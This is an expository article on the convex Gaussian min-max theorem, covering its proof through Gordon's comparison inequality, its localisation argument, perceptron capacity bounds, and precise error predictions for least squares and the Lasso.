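# The convex Gaussian min-max theorem in the analysis of learning algorithms, and its limits for sequential training

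## What question about learning algorithms does the theorem answer?

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT) is a probability result about optimisation problems that contain a large matrix of random numbers. Statisticians and machine-learning theorists use it to calculate how well a trained model will perform. Training usually means choosing the parameters that minimise some measure of misfit on a set of samples. These samples form the random matrix, with one row per sample and one column per parameter. The theorem replaces this problem with a simpler one containing only two random vectors. When the original problem is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one), the two problems have nearly the same optimal value.

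The theorem helps to answer, to leading order, how large a model's error will be when it has p parameters and learns from n samples, with p and n of similar size, say 500 and 1,000. It leads to a formula whose ratio to the true error tends to one as n and p grow, which is much stronger than a bound that holds up to an unknown constant.

To make "similar size" precise, theorists use the proportional regime, in which n and p go to infinity together while the ratio p/n approaches a fixed number γ between zero and infinity. The number of samples per parameter stays near 1/γ however large the problem becomes, so the error does not shrink to zero, but it does become predictable. Each fitted parameter remains random, but the total error sums contributions from all p parameters, and their fluctuations largely cancel. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized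 M-estimators in High-dimensions*, proved that the squared error of a broad class of fits converges to a non-random number in this regime. Their simulations matched the limit once the dimensions reached a few hundred, and in some cases a few tens, so the limit is useful even for fairly small problems.

### Why older theory leaves the number open

Classical statistics keeps the number of parameters p fixed and lets the number of samples n grow. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, trace this approach to the 19th and early 20th centuries, when a typical dataset had few features and many observations. Under that assumption the fitted parameters converge to the true ones, and the theory predicts the size of the error, including its constants. For ordinary least squares with standard Gaussian features and noise of variance σ², the predicted average squared distance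 between fitted and true parameters is σ²p/n. The exact average is σ²p/(n − p − 1). With 500 parameters and 1,000 samples, the classical formula gives 0.5σ², while the exact value is about σ². The formula remains too low by a factor of about two if n and p grow at the same ratio.

Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In its textbook theory, p is fixed and the maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent and approximately normal. Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, reviews the case where p/n instead tends to a constant. The estimate may then not exist, and when it does, its coefficients are typically inflated away from zero. The usual test statistics are also miscalibrated.

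Worst-case bounds do cover large p, but they are too coarse to distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one. One family limits the gap between training error and error on new data for every allowed parameter vector at once. *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) includes such a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. The bound is some constant times LR, where L limits how steeply the loss can change and R is the suitably scaled size of the allowed parameters, and it does not shrink as n grows. The true gap should not vanish either, because logistic regression is biased in this regime.

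Another family of bounds gives the rate at which the error falls with more data, but only up to a constant that the proof does not specify. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi object that loose constants prevent accurate comparison of methods. A method whose error is at most 10 may still be better than one whose error is at most 4. Loose constants also make it impossible to find the best penalty strength or to decide how many more samples are worth collecting. Maleki and colleagues similarly object that many quite different methods are optimal under the minimax criterion, which ranks methods by their worst case, so the criterion gives no reason to choose between them.

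### The fits in question

Let G be the n × p matrix of features, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and let xᵢ be its i-th row. The observations follow a linear model, yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ₀ + zᵢ, where θ₀ is the true parameter vector and zᵢ is noise. An M-estimator is a parameter vector θ̂ that minimises a loss summed over the samples plus a penalty:

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ) + λR(θ).

With the squared loss ℓ(v) = v²/2, two penalties matter most. The ℓ2 penalty R(θ) = ½‖θ‖² gives ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. The ℓ1 penalty R(θ) = Σⱼ|θⱼ| gives the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so suits problems where only a few features matter. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and it has to grow with n for the penalty to stay comparable in size to the loss, which is summed over n samples.

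Let w = θ − θ₀ be the difference between a parameter vector and the true one. For the fitted vector, ‖w‖² is the squared estimation error. On a new sample with Gaussian features, the average squared prediction error is σ² + ‖w‖², where σ² comes from noise that no fit can remove and ‖w‖² comes from imperfect fitting. We cannot compute w from data because θ₀ is unknown, but we can still use it in the analysis.

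### From a fit to a min-max problem

As it stands, the matrix G sits inside the loss, and for most losses that makes it awkward to handle. The convex conjugate takes it out. The conjugate of a function ℓ is

ℓ∗(u) = sup over v of { uv − ℓ(v) }.

For ℓ(v) = v²/2, the expression uv − v²/2 is largest at v = u, so ℓ∗(u) = u²/2 and ℓ is its own conjugate. Conjugating any continuous convex function twice gives back the original function, so ℓ(v) = sup over u of { uv − ℓ∗(u) }. Geometrically, for each slope u, the line uv − ℓ∗(u) touches the graph of ℓ from below, and a convex function is the pointwise maximum of all such lines.

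Now apply this to every sample at once. Since y = Gθ₀ + z, the vector of fitted minus observed values is Gw − z, and the squared loss becomes

½‖Gw − z‖² = max over u of { uᵀGw − uᵀz − ½‖u‖² },

where u has one entry per sample. The maximum occurs at u = Gw − z, so the dual variable u is just the vector of residuals. Adding the penalty turns the whole fit into

min over w, max over u of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) }, with ψ(w, u) = −uᵀz − ½‖u‖² + λR(θ₀ + w).

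In this min-max form, the random matrix appears only in the term uᵀGw, which is linear in u and in w. Everything else is in ψ, which is convex in w and concave in u. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, rewrite a general convex loss the same way, replacing ½‖u‖² with the loss's conjugate. If the loss is the unsquared norm ‖Gw − z‖, for instance, the conjugate is zero when ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and infinite otherwise, so the penalty on u becomes a constraint. The theorem needs bounded sets, and they also show that restricting w and u to large enough balls does not change the solution for these fits.

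The CGMT replaces uᵀGw with ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw, where g and h are standard Gaussian vectors of length n and p, and leaves ψ unchanged. The theorem may therefore apply to any model whose training problem can be written in the min-max form, even one very different from regression. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) uses the theorem to analyse objective perturbation, which protects the privacy of people in a dataset by adding random noise to the training objective before minimising it.

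Two more definitions explain what comes out at the other end. For a convex function f and a number τ > 0, the Moreau envelope of f at x is the minimum over v of

(x − v)²/(2τ) + f(v),

and the proximal operator of f at x is the v that attains this minimum. It is a compromise between staying near x and making f small, with τ setting the exchange rate.

For f(v) = |v| the proximal operator is soft thresholding, which moves x towards zero by τ and stops at zero if x would cross it. With τ = 1 it sends 3 to 2, −1.5 to −0.5 and 0.4 to 0. The Lasso produces exact zeros because soft thresholding sends every x within τ of zero to zero. The ridge penalty f(v) = v²/2 gives x/(1 + τ), which is zero only when x is. The Moreau envelope of |v| equals x²/(2τ) for |x| ≤ τ and |x| − τ/2 beyond, so it replaces the sharp corner at zero with a smooth parabola, giving a curve that statisticians call the Huber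 loss.

These functions appear because the simplified problem nearly separates into one problem per coordinate. Without G, the coordinates of w affect one another only through a few shared scalars such as ‖w‖. Once those scalars are fixed, each coordinate's problem balances closeness to a noisy observation against a penalty, and a proximal operator gives the solution. For the Lasso, *The distribution of the Lasso* (2018) shows that the solution of the simplified problem is, with high probability, close to a vector obtained by soft-thresholding each true coefficient plus Gaussian noise. Similarly, in the 2016 analysis by Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, a loss summed over samples and the noise distribution affect the limiting error only through the loss's average Moreau envelope, which is smooth even when the loss has corners.

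### One fit, or many

Ridge regression and the Lasso are one-shot estimators, meaning that each solves a single optimisation problem on a single dataset. For example, an estate agent might fit one ridge regression to last year's house sales and then quote prices from it. *RAPTOR* (2026) applies the CGMT to another one-shot estimator, the logistic probe with a ridge penalty. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a neural network.

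Much training does not look like this. In an online procedure, every step uses new samples. A mail provider's spam filter might adjust its weights on each day's messages and never use those messages again. In a multi-stage procedure, the result of one fit shapes the next. A hospital could run a Lasso on 1,000 patient records to select which of 500 measurements predict readmission, then fit an unpenalised regression to the selected measurements using the same records. A many-step procedure on reused data returns to the same samples repeatedly, as when a photo app trains a classifier with fifty passes of gradient descent over one labelled album. The steps can also be large. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (2026) concerns a procedure that solves a whole linear program at each step, always with the same random matrix.

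Mathematically, these cases differ in whether each step uses fresh or reused data. The spam filter's weights this morning depend only on past messages. If the messages are independent, today's matrix is independent of those weights, and today's update is a new problem with a known starting point. The hospital reuses its records for the second regression. Its Lasso selected certain columns partly because they happened to line up with the noise in those records, so given the selection, the records no longer behave like independent Gaussian numbers. In the min-max form, ψ for the second regression contains the output of the first, which depends on the matrix G, but the theorem assumes that ψ is independent of G.

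The hospital could split its records and use a different half for each stage. That restores independence and simplifies the analysis, but it makes the method worse, because each stage then has only n/2 samples and a ratio of 2γ. Predicting the error of the procedure people actually run requires accounting for the reuse of the same records in both stages.

### Where the theorem came from

The theorem grew out of inequalities that compare two families of Gaussian variables. In *The One-Sided Barrier Problem for Gaussian Noise* (1962), David Slepian studied the probability that a random Gaussian signal stays nonnegative over a period of time. By Slepian's lemma, which dates from the same year, the more strongly correlated of two Gaussian families with equal variances tends to have the smaller maximum. Yehoram Gordon extended the comparison from maxima to min-max values in 1985, and in 1988 used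 it to show when a random subspace is likely to miss a given set, a result known as "escape through a mesh". Gordon's inequality bounds the random-matrix problem from one side only. In *A framework to characterize performance of LASSO algorithms* (2013), Stojnic combined it with convex duality to get the other bound for a constrained form of the Lasso, and the resulting error formula agreed with one that other researchers had already derived by a different route. Oymak, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi extended the approach to general convex penalties in *The Squared-Error of Generalized LASSO* (2013). A year later, Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi stated the argument as a theorem about convex-concave problems, independent of the Lasso. The theorem is still in regular use. For example, *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) uses it to control the probability of rare events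 as well as typical ones.

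## What does the theorem say, and why is it true?

The theorem compares the min-max problem that contains G with the simpler one that contains g and h. Let w range over a set S_w of vectors of length p, and u over a set S_u of vectors of length n, and call ψ(w, u) the payoff. The primary problem is

Φ(G) = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) }.

The auxiliary problem, with g and h independent of each other, is

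φ(g, h) = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u of { ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u) }.

With 1,000 samples and 250 parameters, the primary problem depends on 250,000 random numbers and the auxiliary problem on 1,250.

Holding one variable fixed helps explain the replacement. For a fixed w, the vector Gw has n independent Gaussian entries of variance ‖w‖², so it has the same distribution as ‖w‖g. For a fixed u, Gᵀu has the same distribution as ‖u‖h. The auxiliary problem contains one term built from each of these vectors. This is not a proof, because the optimal w and u both depend on G, and a proof has to handle all pairs (w, u) at once.

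### The two bounds

Assume that S_w and S_u are compact (closed and bounded) and that ψ is continuous. Then for every number c,

P(Φ(G) < c) ≤ 2 P(φ(g, h) ≤ c).

This lower-tail bound needs no convexity. If the auxiliary value is very unlikely to fall below c, then so is the primary value. Now assume in addition that both sets are convex and that ψ is convex in w and concave in u. Then the upper tail obeys the same kind of bound:

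P(Φ(G) > c) ≤ 2 P(φ(g, h) ≥ c).

Adding the two inequalities gives P(|Φ − μ| > t) ≤ 2 P(|φ − μ| ≥ t) for every μ and every t > 0. For example, if φ has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being at least t away from μ, then Φ has at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of being more than t away.

Both bounds hold for every n and p, so the proportional regime matters only later, when one computes what φ converges to. In their 2014 paper, Thrampoulidis and colleagues also work out how tightly the values cluster. If R_w and R_u are the largest norms in the two sets, then in the convex case

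P(|Φ(G) − E φ(g, h)| > t) ≤ 4 exp(−t² / (4R_w²R_u²)).

In a regression, u holds n residuals, so R_u grows like √n, while the optimal value is a sum over samples and grows like n. The value per sample therefore fluctuates by about 1/√n.

The payoff ψ must be independent of G, and the hospital's second regression broke this condition. The payoff can still be random. In a single regression, ψ contains the noise z and the true parameters θ₀, and the theorem applies because we can fix their values first and then treat G as the only source of randomness.

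### Gordon's comparison

The proof rests on an inequality about two tables of Gaussian variables with mean zero, X_ij and Y_ij, where i labels the row and j the column. Suppose that

- corresponding entries have equal variances,
- two entries in the same row are at most as strongly correlated in Y as in X,
- two entries in different rows are at least as strongly correlated in Y as in X.

Then, for any fixed thresholds λ_ij, Y is at least as likely as X to have, in every row, at least one entry that reaches its threshold. When all the thresholds equal c, this happens exactly when the minimum over i of the maximum over j is at least c, so the min-max value of Y tends to be larger.

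Both correlation conditions make the min-max larger. Less correlation within a row makes the row's maximum larger, as in Slepian's lemma. More correlation between rows makes the smallest of the row maxima larger. For example, the minimum of two independent standard Gaussian variables averages about −0.56, but if the two are perfectly correlated, they are the same variable and their minimum averages 0.

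To prove the inequality, one moves gradually from one table to the other. Take X and Y independent of each other and let Z(t) = √t·Y + √(1 − t)·X, which is X at t = 0 and Y at t = 1. Let f be a suitable smooth approximation to the indicator of the event, so that the mean of f(Z(t)) is close to the event's probability. Gaussian integration by parts gives the rate at which this mean changes:

d/dt E f(Z(t)) = ½ Σ (E[Y_a Y_b] − E[X_a X_b]) · E[∂²f/∂z_a∂z_b],

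where the sum runs over all pairs of entries a and b. No term is negative:

- If a and b are the same entry, the variances agree and the term is zero.
- If they share a row, one success is enough, so raising one entry makes it less useful to raise the other. The second derivative is then negative or zero, and so is the difference in covariances.
- If they lie in different rows, the event needs both rows to succeed, so raising one entry makes it more useful to raise the other. The second derivative is positive or zero, and again the covariance difference has the same sign.

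The mean of f therefore never decreases along the path from X to Y. Cosson and Massoulié (2026) sketch this kind of argument in *The value of random zero-sum games* using Kahane's inequality, a more general comparison of Gaussian families that also implies Slepian's lemma.

### The lower-tail bound

To use the comparison, let each w be a row and each u a column. The auxiliary process is X(w, u) = ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw. The primary process uᵀGw will not do as Y, because its variance is ‖w‖²‖u‖² and that of X is twice as large. Adding an independent scalar Gaussian s, multiplied by the two norms, makes up the difference:

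Y(w, u) = uᵀGw + s‖w‖‖u‖.

For two pairs (w, u) and (w′, u′), the covariances are

- for Y: (w·w′)(u·u′) + ‖w‖‖w′‖‖u‖‖u′‖,
- for X: ‖w‖‖w′‖(u·u′) + ‖u‖‖u′‖(w·w′).

Subtracting the covariance of X from that of Y leaves a product:

(‖w‖‖w′‖ − w·w′)(‖u‖‖u′‖ − u·u′).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, neither factor can be negative. When w = w′ the first factor is zero, so within a row the two processes have identical covariances. Between rows, Y is at least as correlated as X. These are the conditions of Gordon's inequality. For any single w, the inner maximum over u therefore has the same distribution in both problems. The maxima for different w move together more in the primary problem, so the outer minimum is less likely to be unusually low.

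The value of the modified primary problem, with s included, is at least c exactly when every w has some u with Y(w, u) ≥ c − ψ(w, u). The payoff ψ therefore enters through the thresholds λ = c − ψ(w, u). Gordon's inequality holds for any fixed thresholds, so ψ can have any shape. Gordon's version from the 1980s kept u on the unit sphere and let ψ depend only on w. Thrampoulidis and colleagues state the result for general compact sets and a payoff that depends on both variables.

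The inequality covers only finite tables, and the sets are usually infinite, so the proof approximates them with a fine grid. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that using a grid of spacing δ raises the modified primary value by at most (‖G‖ + |s|)R_uδ plus a small change in ψ, where ‖G‖ is the largest singular value of G and rarely exceeds √n + √p by much. This increase vanishes as δ shrinks. *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* (2026), which concerns whether an ellipsoid can pass through a set of random points, gives a short, full proof along the same lines, using a scalar Gaussian and increasingly fine grids. That proof also requires no convexity.

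The last step removes s, and this step costs the factor of 2. Half the time s is negative. The added term s‖w‖‖u‖ then lowers the objective everywhere or leaves it unchanged, so the modified value is at most Φ(G). Since s is independent of G, the modified value falls below c at least half as often as Φ(G) does. Hence

P(Φ(G) < c) ≤ 2 P(modified value < c) ≤ 2 P(φ(g, h) ≤ c).

The factor hardly matters when the probability on the right is close to zero, which is the case of interest. But near the middle of the distribution, where that probability is a half or more, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information.

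Removing s also makes the other half of the theorem possible. The term s‖w‖‖u‖ is convex in each variable when s is positive and concave in each when s is negative, so a problem containing it is not convex-concave in general, even if ψ is.

### The upper-tail bound

Convexity enters the proof at a single point. Sion's minimax theorem allows one to exchange the minimum and the maximum when the sets are compact and convex and the objective is continuous and convex-concave. The term uᵀGw is linear in each variable, so under the convexity assumptions the whole primary objective qualifies, and

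Φ(G) = max over u, min over w of { uᵀGw + ψ(w, u) }.

Changing the sign turns this into a min-max problem again, with the two variables in opposite roles:

−Φ(G) = min over u, max over w of { −uᵀGw − ψ(w, u) }.

The matrix −G has the same distribution as G, so the lower-tail bound applies to −Φ(G). Flipping the signs of g and h, which also leaves their distribution unchanged, gives

P(Φ(G) > c) ≤ 2 P(max over u, min over w of { ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw + ψ(w, u) } ≥ c).

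The right-hand side contains the auxiliary objective with the maximum outside the minimum. A max-min value never exceeds the corresponding min-max value, so the probability that the max-min value reaches c is at most the probability that φ(g, h) does, which completes the proof. We use this inequality because Sion's theorem, which would let us swap the minimum and maximum, requires a convex-concave objective, and the auxiliary objective usually isn't one. For example, ‖w‖gᵀu is concave in w whenever gᵀu is negative.

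Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that convexity is sufficient here but not necessary. Any other condition that lets the minimum and maximum in the primary problem be swapped without changing its value would also work.

A random zero-sum game is perhaps the simplest example where both halves of the theorem apply. One player chooses a probability distribution w over the columns of G, the other chooses a distribution u over its rows, and the first pays the second uᵀGw on average. The term ψ is zero, and the sets of distributions are convex. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play does not affect the value of such a game.

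For a square matrix with n rows, experiments in the 1980s suggested that the value of the game is typically of size 1/n, but the best proven bound was of order 1/√n. Cosson and Massoulié use the comparison to prove the 1/n size. Let g⁺ be g with its negative entries set to zero, and let h⁻ contain the absolute values of the negative entries of h, with zeros elsewhere. With high probability, the auxiliary value lies between two positive constant multiples of (‖g⁺‖ − ‖h⁻‖)/n. Each norm is close to √(n/2) and fluctuates by an amount that does not grow with n, so their difference stays bounded and the value is of size 1/n.

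### The smallest singular value

For the smallest singular value of G, the comparison gives only one side. When n > p, this number measures how close the columns of G come to being linearly dependent, and hence how unstable a least-squares fit can become. It is a min-max value with ψ = 0:

σ_min(G) = min over ‖w‖ = 1 of ‖Gw‖ = min over ‖w‖ = 1, max over ‖u‖ = 1 of uᵀGw.

With both norms equal to one, the auxiliary objective is gᵀu + hᵀw. The best u points along g and the best w points against h, so the auxiliary value is ‖g‖ − ‖h‖, which is close to √n − √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give the resulting bound:

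P(σ_min(G) < √n − √p − t) ≤ 4 exp(−t²/4).

For n = 1,000 and p = 250, √n − √p is about 31.6 − 15.8 = 15.8. For t = 5, the smallest singular value exceeds 10.8 with probability greater than 99%.

The theorem gives no matching upper bound, because the unit sphere is not convex. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum would change the value from about 15.8 to zero, since the matrix has more rows than columns and some unit vector u therefore satisfies Gᵀu = 0. Replacing the sphere with the solid ball, which is convex, does not help, because w = 0 then makes the minimum zero. The lower bound is nonetheless sharp in the proportional regime, where σ_min(G)/√n converges to 1 − √(p/n) by the Bai–Yin law, a result from random matrix theory.

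### A problem where the bound is loose

Without convexity the comparison can also be far off, and a simple model of a classifier gives a clean example. A perceptron classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. Its storage capacity is the largest number of random patterns per weight that it can classify correctly. With n patterns and p weights, and with the patterns' labels absorbed into the signs of the matrix, the question is whether some allowed w satisfies Gw ≥ κ in every coordinate, where κ is a required safety margin. Stojnic (2013), in *Discrete perceptrons*, writes this as a min-max problem:

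min over w, max over u ≥ 0 with ‖u‖ = 1 of { κ Σᵢ uᵢ − uᵀGw }.

If the value is positive, every w violates at least one constraint and no solution exists.

Suppose first that w can be any unit vector, and take κ = 0. The auxiliary value is ‖g⁺‖ − ‖h‖, or about √(n/2) − √p, which becomes positive once n/p exceeds 2. This matches the true capacity, which mathematicians knew long before this argument. The comparison is exact for every κ ≥ 0 because the problem is equivalent to a convex one. If a vector of length less than one meets a positive margin, stretching it to length one increases the margin, so replacing the sphere by the ball doesn't change the answer. For κ < 0, the ball contains the useless solution w = 0, so this replacement fails and the comparison gives only an upper bound on the capacity. Stojnic has shown that the true capacity is below this bound for some negative margins.

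In the binary perceptron, every weight is ±1/√p, so the allowed set is the corners of a cube. The best corner for the auxiliary problem has the opposite sign to h in each coordinate, which contributes −Σⱼ|hⱼ|/√p, or about −√(2p/π). At κ = 0 the auxiliary value is then close to √(n/2) − √(2p/π), which is positive when n/p exceeds 4/π ≈ 1.27. The comparison therefore rules out solutions above 1.27 patterns per weight.

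A simple counting argument gives a better upper bound of 1. A given corner satisfies all n constraints with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ᵖ corners, so the expected number of solutions tends to zero when n/p > 1. The true capacity is lower still, about 0.833. Krauth and Mézard predicted this number in 1989 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) notes that a proof took decades, whereas convexity had settled the spherical case for κ ≥ 0. Ding and Sun, and separately Huang, reduced the proof to numerical conditions, and *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified the remaining ones with interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds every rounding error.

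For 1,000 binary weights, Gordon's comparison rules out solutions beyond 1,273 patterns and a counting argument rules them out beyond 1,000, but solutions stop existing near 833. In *Binary perceptrons capacity via fully lifted random duality theory* (2023), Stojnic recovers this ratio of 0.833 patterns per weight numerically, using a refined comparison with several layers of Gaussian vectors in place of the single pair g and h.

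### From optimal values to minimisers

The theorem so far concerns only the minimum value of a training problem, but we usually want to know about the minimiser, such as its error ‖w‖² in the regression of the previous section. The localisation argument uses minimum values to locate the minimiser. Suppose we expect the minimiser to lie in some set S, such as the vectors whose norm is within ε of a predicted value α. If the minimum over w outside S is strictly higher than the unrestricted minimum, the minimiser must lie in S.

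Neither primary minimum is easy to compute directly, but the auxiliary problem can stand in for both. In the version that Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved in 2016, S is any open subset of S_w and φ_out is the auxiliary value when w must stay outside S. Suppose there are constants a, b and η > 0 with b ≥ a + 3η such that

- φ < a + η with probability at least 1 − q,
- φ_out > b − η with probability at least 1 − q.

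Then the primary minimiser lies in S with probability at least 1 − 4q.

Suppose the auxiliary value per sample is close to 0.50, and requiring ‖w‖ to lie outside the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 raises it to 0.53. Suppose also that each of these values deviates by more than η = 0.01 with probability at most q = 0.001. By the upper-tail bound, the primary value per sample exceeds 0.51 with probability at most 0.002. By the lower-tail bound, the restricted primary value falls below 0.52 with probability at most 0.002. If neither happens, every w with a norm outside the interval has an objective value of at least 0.52 per sample, while the optimal value is at most 0.51. The fitted error norm therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.1 with probability at least 0.996.

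The argument needs only a lower bound on the restricted problem and an upper bound on the unrestricted one. The lower bound holds for any compact set, so it applies even though the vectors outside a spherical shell do not form a convex set. The upper bound requires convexity, which the unrestricted problem has. The set S can also be defined by properties other than the norm. For example, it can contain all vectors in which the fraction of entries above some level is close to a predicted number.

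The argument finds the right centre for the error norm but overstates its spread. If leaving a shell of half-width ε raises the value per sample by a multiple of ε², and that value fluctuates by about 1/√n, then the argument can only resolve widths down to order n^(−1/4). For ordinary least squares, the error norm fluctuates on the smaller scale n^(−1/2).

### What the comparison leaves out

Every inequality above compares a probability computed from G with one computed from g and h. The proof does not construct g and h from G, so the theorem provides no coupling, that is, no way to generate all three together so that the two solutions nearly coincide. It therefore cannot be used to convert a particular dataset into a matching g and h and compute the fitted parameters from them. Independent draws would not produce nearby solutions either. In unpenalised least squares, the error vector is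 equally likely to point in any direction, so in high dimension the error vectors of independently drawn primary and auxiliary solutions are almost perpendicular, even though their lengths agree. Because the theorem compares only probabilities, the set S in the localisation argument has to be chosen without looking at G.

The theorem also says nothing direct about how two solutions from the same data relate to each other. Suppose an analyst fits ridge regression twice to one dataset, with two penalty strengths, and obtains error vectors w₁ and w₂. Applying the theorem to each fit separately predicts both lengths, and both predictions hold at once with high probability. But the average of the two fits has squared error

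¼(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + 2 w₁·w₂),

which depends on the inner product. If both lengths are 1, the squared error of the average can be anything from 0 to 1, and it is 0.75 when w₁·w₂ = 0.5. Putting both fits into a single min-max problem does not solve this, because the objective then contains u₁ᵀGw₁ + u₂ᵀGw₂, with the same matrix in two terms, and the covariance difference no longer reduces to the single product that made Gordon's inequality applicable.

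## How does it predict the error of a regression?

For every prediction, we write the fit as a min-max problem, replace it with the auxiliary problem, reduce that to a problem over a few scalars, and minimise over them. We start with ordinary least squares because we can check the answer against an exact formula.

### Least squares from start to finish

Let γ = p/n be below 1, and write the noise as σz, where z now has independent standard Gaussian entries, so that y = Gθ₀ + σz. Least squares minimises ‖y − Gθ‖. In terms of the error w, this is ‖σz − Gw‖. For this unsquared norm the dual variable stays in the unit ball, so the fit solves

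min over w, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of { uᵀGw − σuᵀz }.

Here ψ(w, u) = −σuᵀz. It is linear in u and independent of G, so both halves of the theorem apply once we confine w to a large ball. The auxiliary problem is

min over w, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of { ‖w‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀw − σuᵀz }.

Split u into a length β and a direction. The direction matters only through the inner product of u with ‖w‖g − σz, so the best u points along that vector. The objective becomes

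β( ‖ ‖w‖g − σz ‖ + hᵀw ).

This is linear in β, so the best β is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 otherwise. Next, fix the length α = ‖w‖ and choose the direction of w. Only hᵀw depends on it, and the smallest value, −α‖h‖, occurs when w points against h. The auxiliary value is therefore

min over α ≥ 0 of max( 0, ‖αg − σz‖ − α‖h‖ ).

A problem over n + p variables now has one. This is the scalarisation step, and it has used no approximation.

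The approximation comes next. The entries of αg − σz are independent Gaussians with variance α² + σ², so the length of this vector is close to √n·√(α² + σ²). Similarly, ‖h‖ is close to √p. Both lengths fluctuate by an amount that does not grow with n. To leading order we have to minimise

f(α) = √n·√(α² + σ²) − α√p.

Setting the derivative to zero gives α²/(α² + σ²) = p/n = γ, and hence

α² = σ²γ/(1 − γ).

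At this α, f equals σ√(n(1 − γ)). The original problem has the same optimal value, so the theorem predicts the length of the residual vector as well as the error.

We still need the localisation argument to conclude that the fitted ‖w‖ is close to α. The forbidden set, where ‖w‖ differs from α by at least ε, depends only on the length of w, so the same scalarisation applies and we only have to compare values of f. Take σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and n = 1,000,000. The minimum of f is 707.1 at α = 1, and forcing ‖w‖ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 raises it to 713.5. This increase is about five times the standard deviation of the auxiliary value, which is about 1.2, so it is large enough for the argument to work. With n = 1,000 the same restriction raises the minimum by only 0.2, which is too little for the argument to work, although the prediction itself is already very accurate.

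For σ = 1, the prediction compares with the exact random-matrix average, σ²p/(n − p − 1), as follows:

| γ | Predicted ‖w‖² | Exact average, n = 1,000 | Exact average, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.002 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.02 | 4.21 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.09 | 10 |

The predicted residual also matches a direct calculation. The least-squares residual is the part of the noise orthogonal to the p columns of G, and its squared length averages exactly σ²(n − p) = σ²n(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the mean squared residual on the training data is therefore 0.1σ², while the mean squared error on a new sample is σ² + ‖w‖² = 10σ².

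A constraint on the fit changes a single number in this calculation. Suppose w may only point in directions that belong to some convex cone. The best direction then lowers hᵀw by α√D instead of α√p, where D is the average squared length of the projection of h onto the cone. Geometers call D the cone's statistical dimension. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the resulting error in their 2016 paper:

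‖w‖² = σ²D/(n − D).

For example, suppose an analyst knows that none of 500 coefficients is negative, but not that 50 are positive and the rest are zero. The estimates of the 50 can be too high or too low, while the estimates of the other 450 can only be too high, so D = 50 + 450/2 = 275. With 1,000 samples, and noise small compared with the positive coefficients, the squared error is 275/725 ≈ 0.38σ², compared with σ² without the sign constraint.

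### The Lasso

The Lasso has no closed-form solution, so here the recipe earns its keep. Its min-max form is

min over w, max over u of { uᵀGw − σuᵀz − ½‖u‖² + λΣⱼ|θ₀ⱼ + wⱼ| }.

We pass to the auxiliary problem, write the length of u as β√n and choose its direction as before. Divided by n, the objective is then close to

β√(‖w‖² + σ²) + βhᵀw/√n − β²/2 + (λ/n)Σⱼ|θ₀ⱼ + wⱼ|.

This time we cannot choose the direction of w freely, because the penalty depends on every coordinate separately. But the coordinates affect one another only through the square root. The identity

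√x = min over τ > 0 of { x/(2τ) + τ/2 }

removes it at the price of one more scalar. The best τ equals √(‖w‖² + σ²), which is the root mean squared prediction error on a new sample.

For a fixed τ and β, the problem splits into p separate ones. To keep their sizes stable as n grows, measure coefficients in units of 1/√n. Let bⱼ = √n·θ₀ⱼ, v = √n·wⱼ and μ = λ/√n. These units are natural because, if we knew all the other coefficients, least squares would estimate a single bⱼ with standard error close to σ. Averaging over the coordinates gives the scalar saddle problem from which *The distribution of the Lasso* starts:

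max over β ≥ 0, min over τ ≥ σ of
(β/2)(σ²/τ + τ) − β²/2 + γ·E min over v of { βv²/(2τ) − βZv + μ|B + v| }.

Here Z is a standard Gaussian number and B is a coefficient picked at random from b₁, …, b_p. The maximum over β can be moved outside the minimum over w because the objective before the split is convex in w and concave in β.

Completing the square shows that the inner problem defines a proximal operator of the absolute value. Its solution is B + v = soft(B + τZ; μτ/β), where soft(x; t) is soft thresholding of x at level t. Setting the derivatives in τ and β to zero then gives two equations:

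τ² = σ² + γ·E[ (soft(B + τZ; μτ/β) − B)² ],

β = τ( 1 − γ·P(|B + τZ| > μτ/β) ).

The same equations arise from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm for such problems, as *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (Malik and Hassibi, 2026) discusses.

Each Lasso estimate therefore behaves as if it were computed by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the true coefficient and soft-thresholding the result. The noise level τ exceeds σ because errors in the other coefficients act as extra noise. The equation for τ is a consistency condition, since τ and the errors determine each other.

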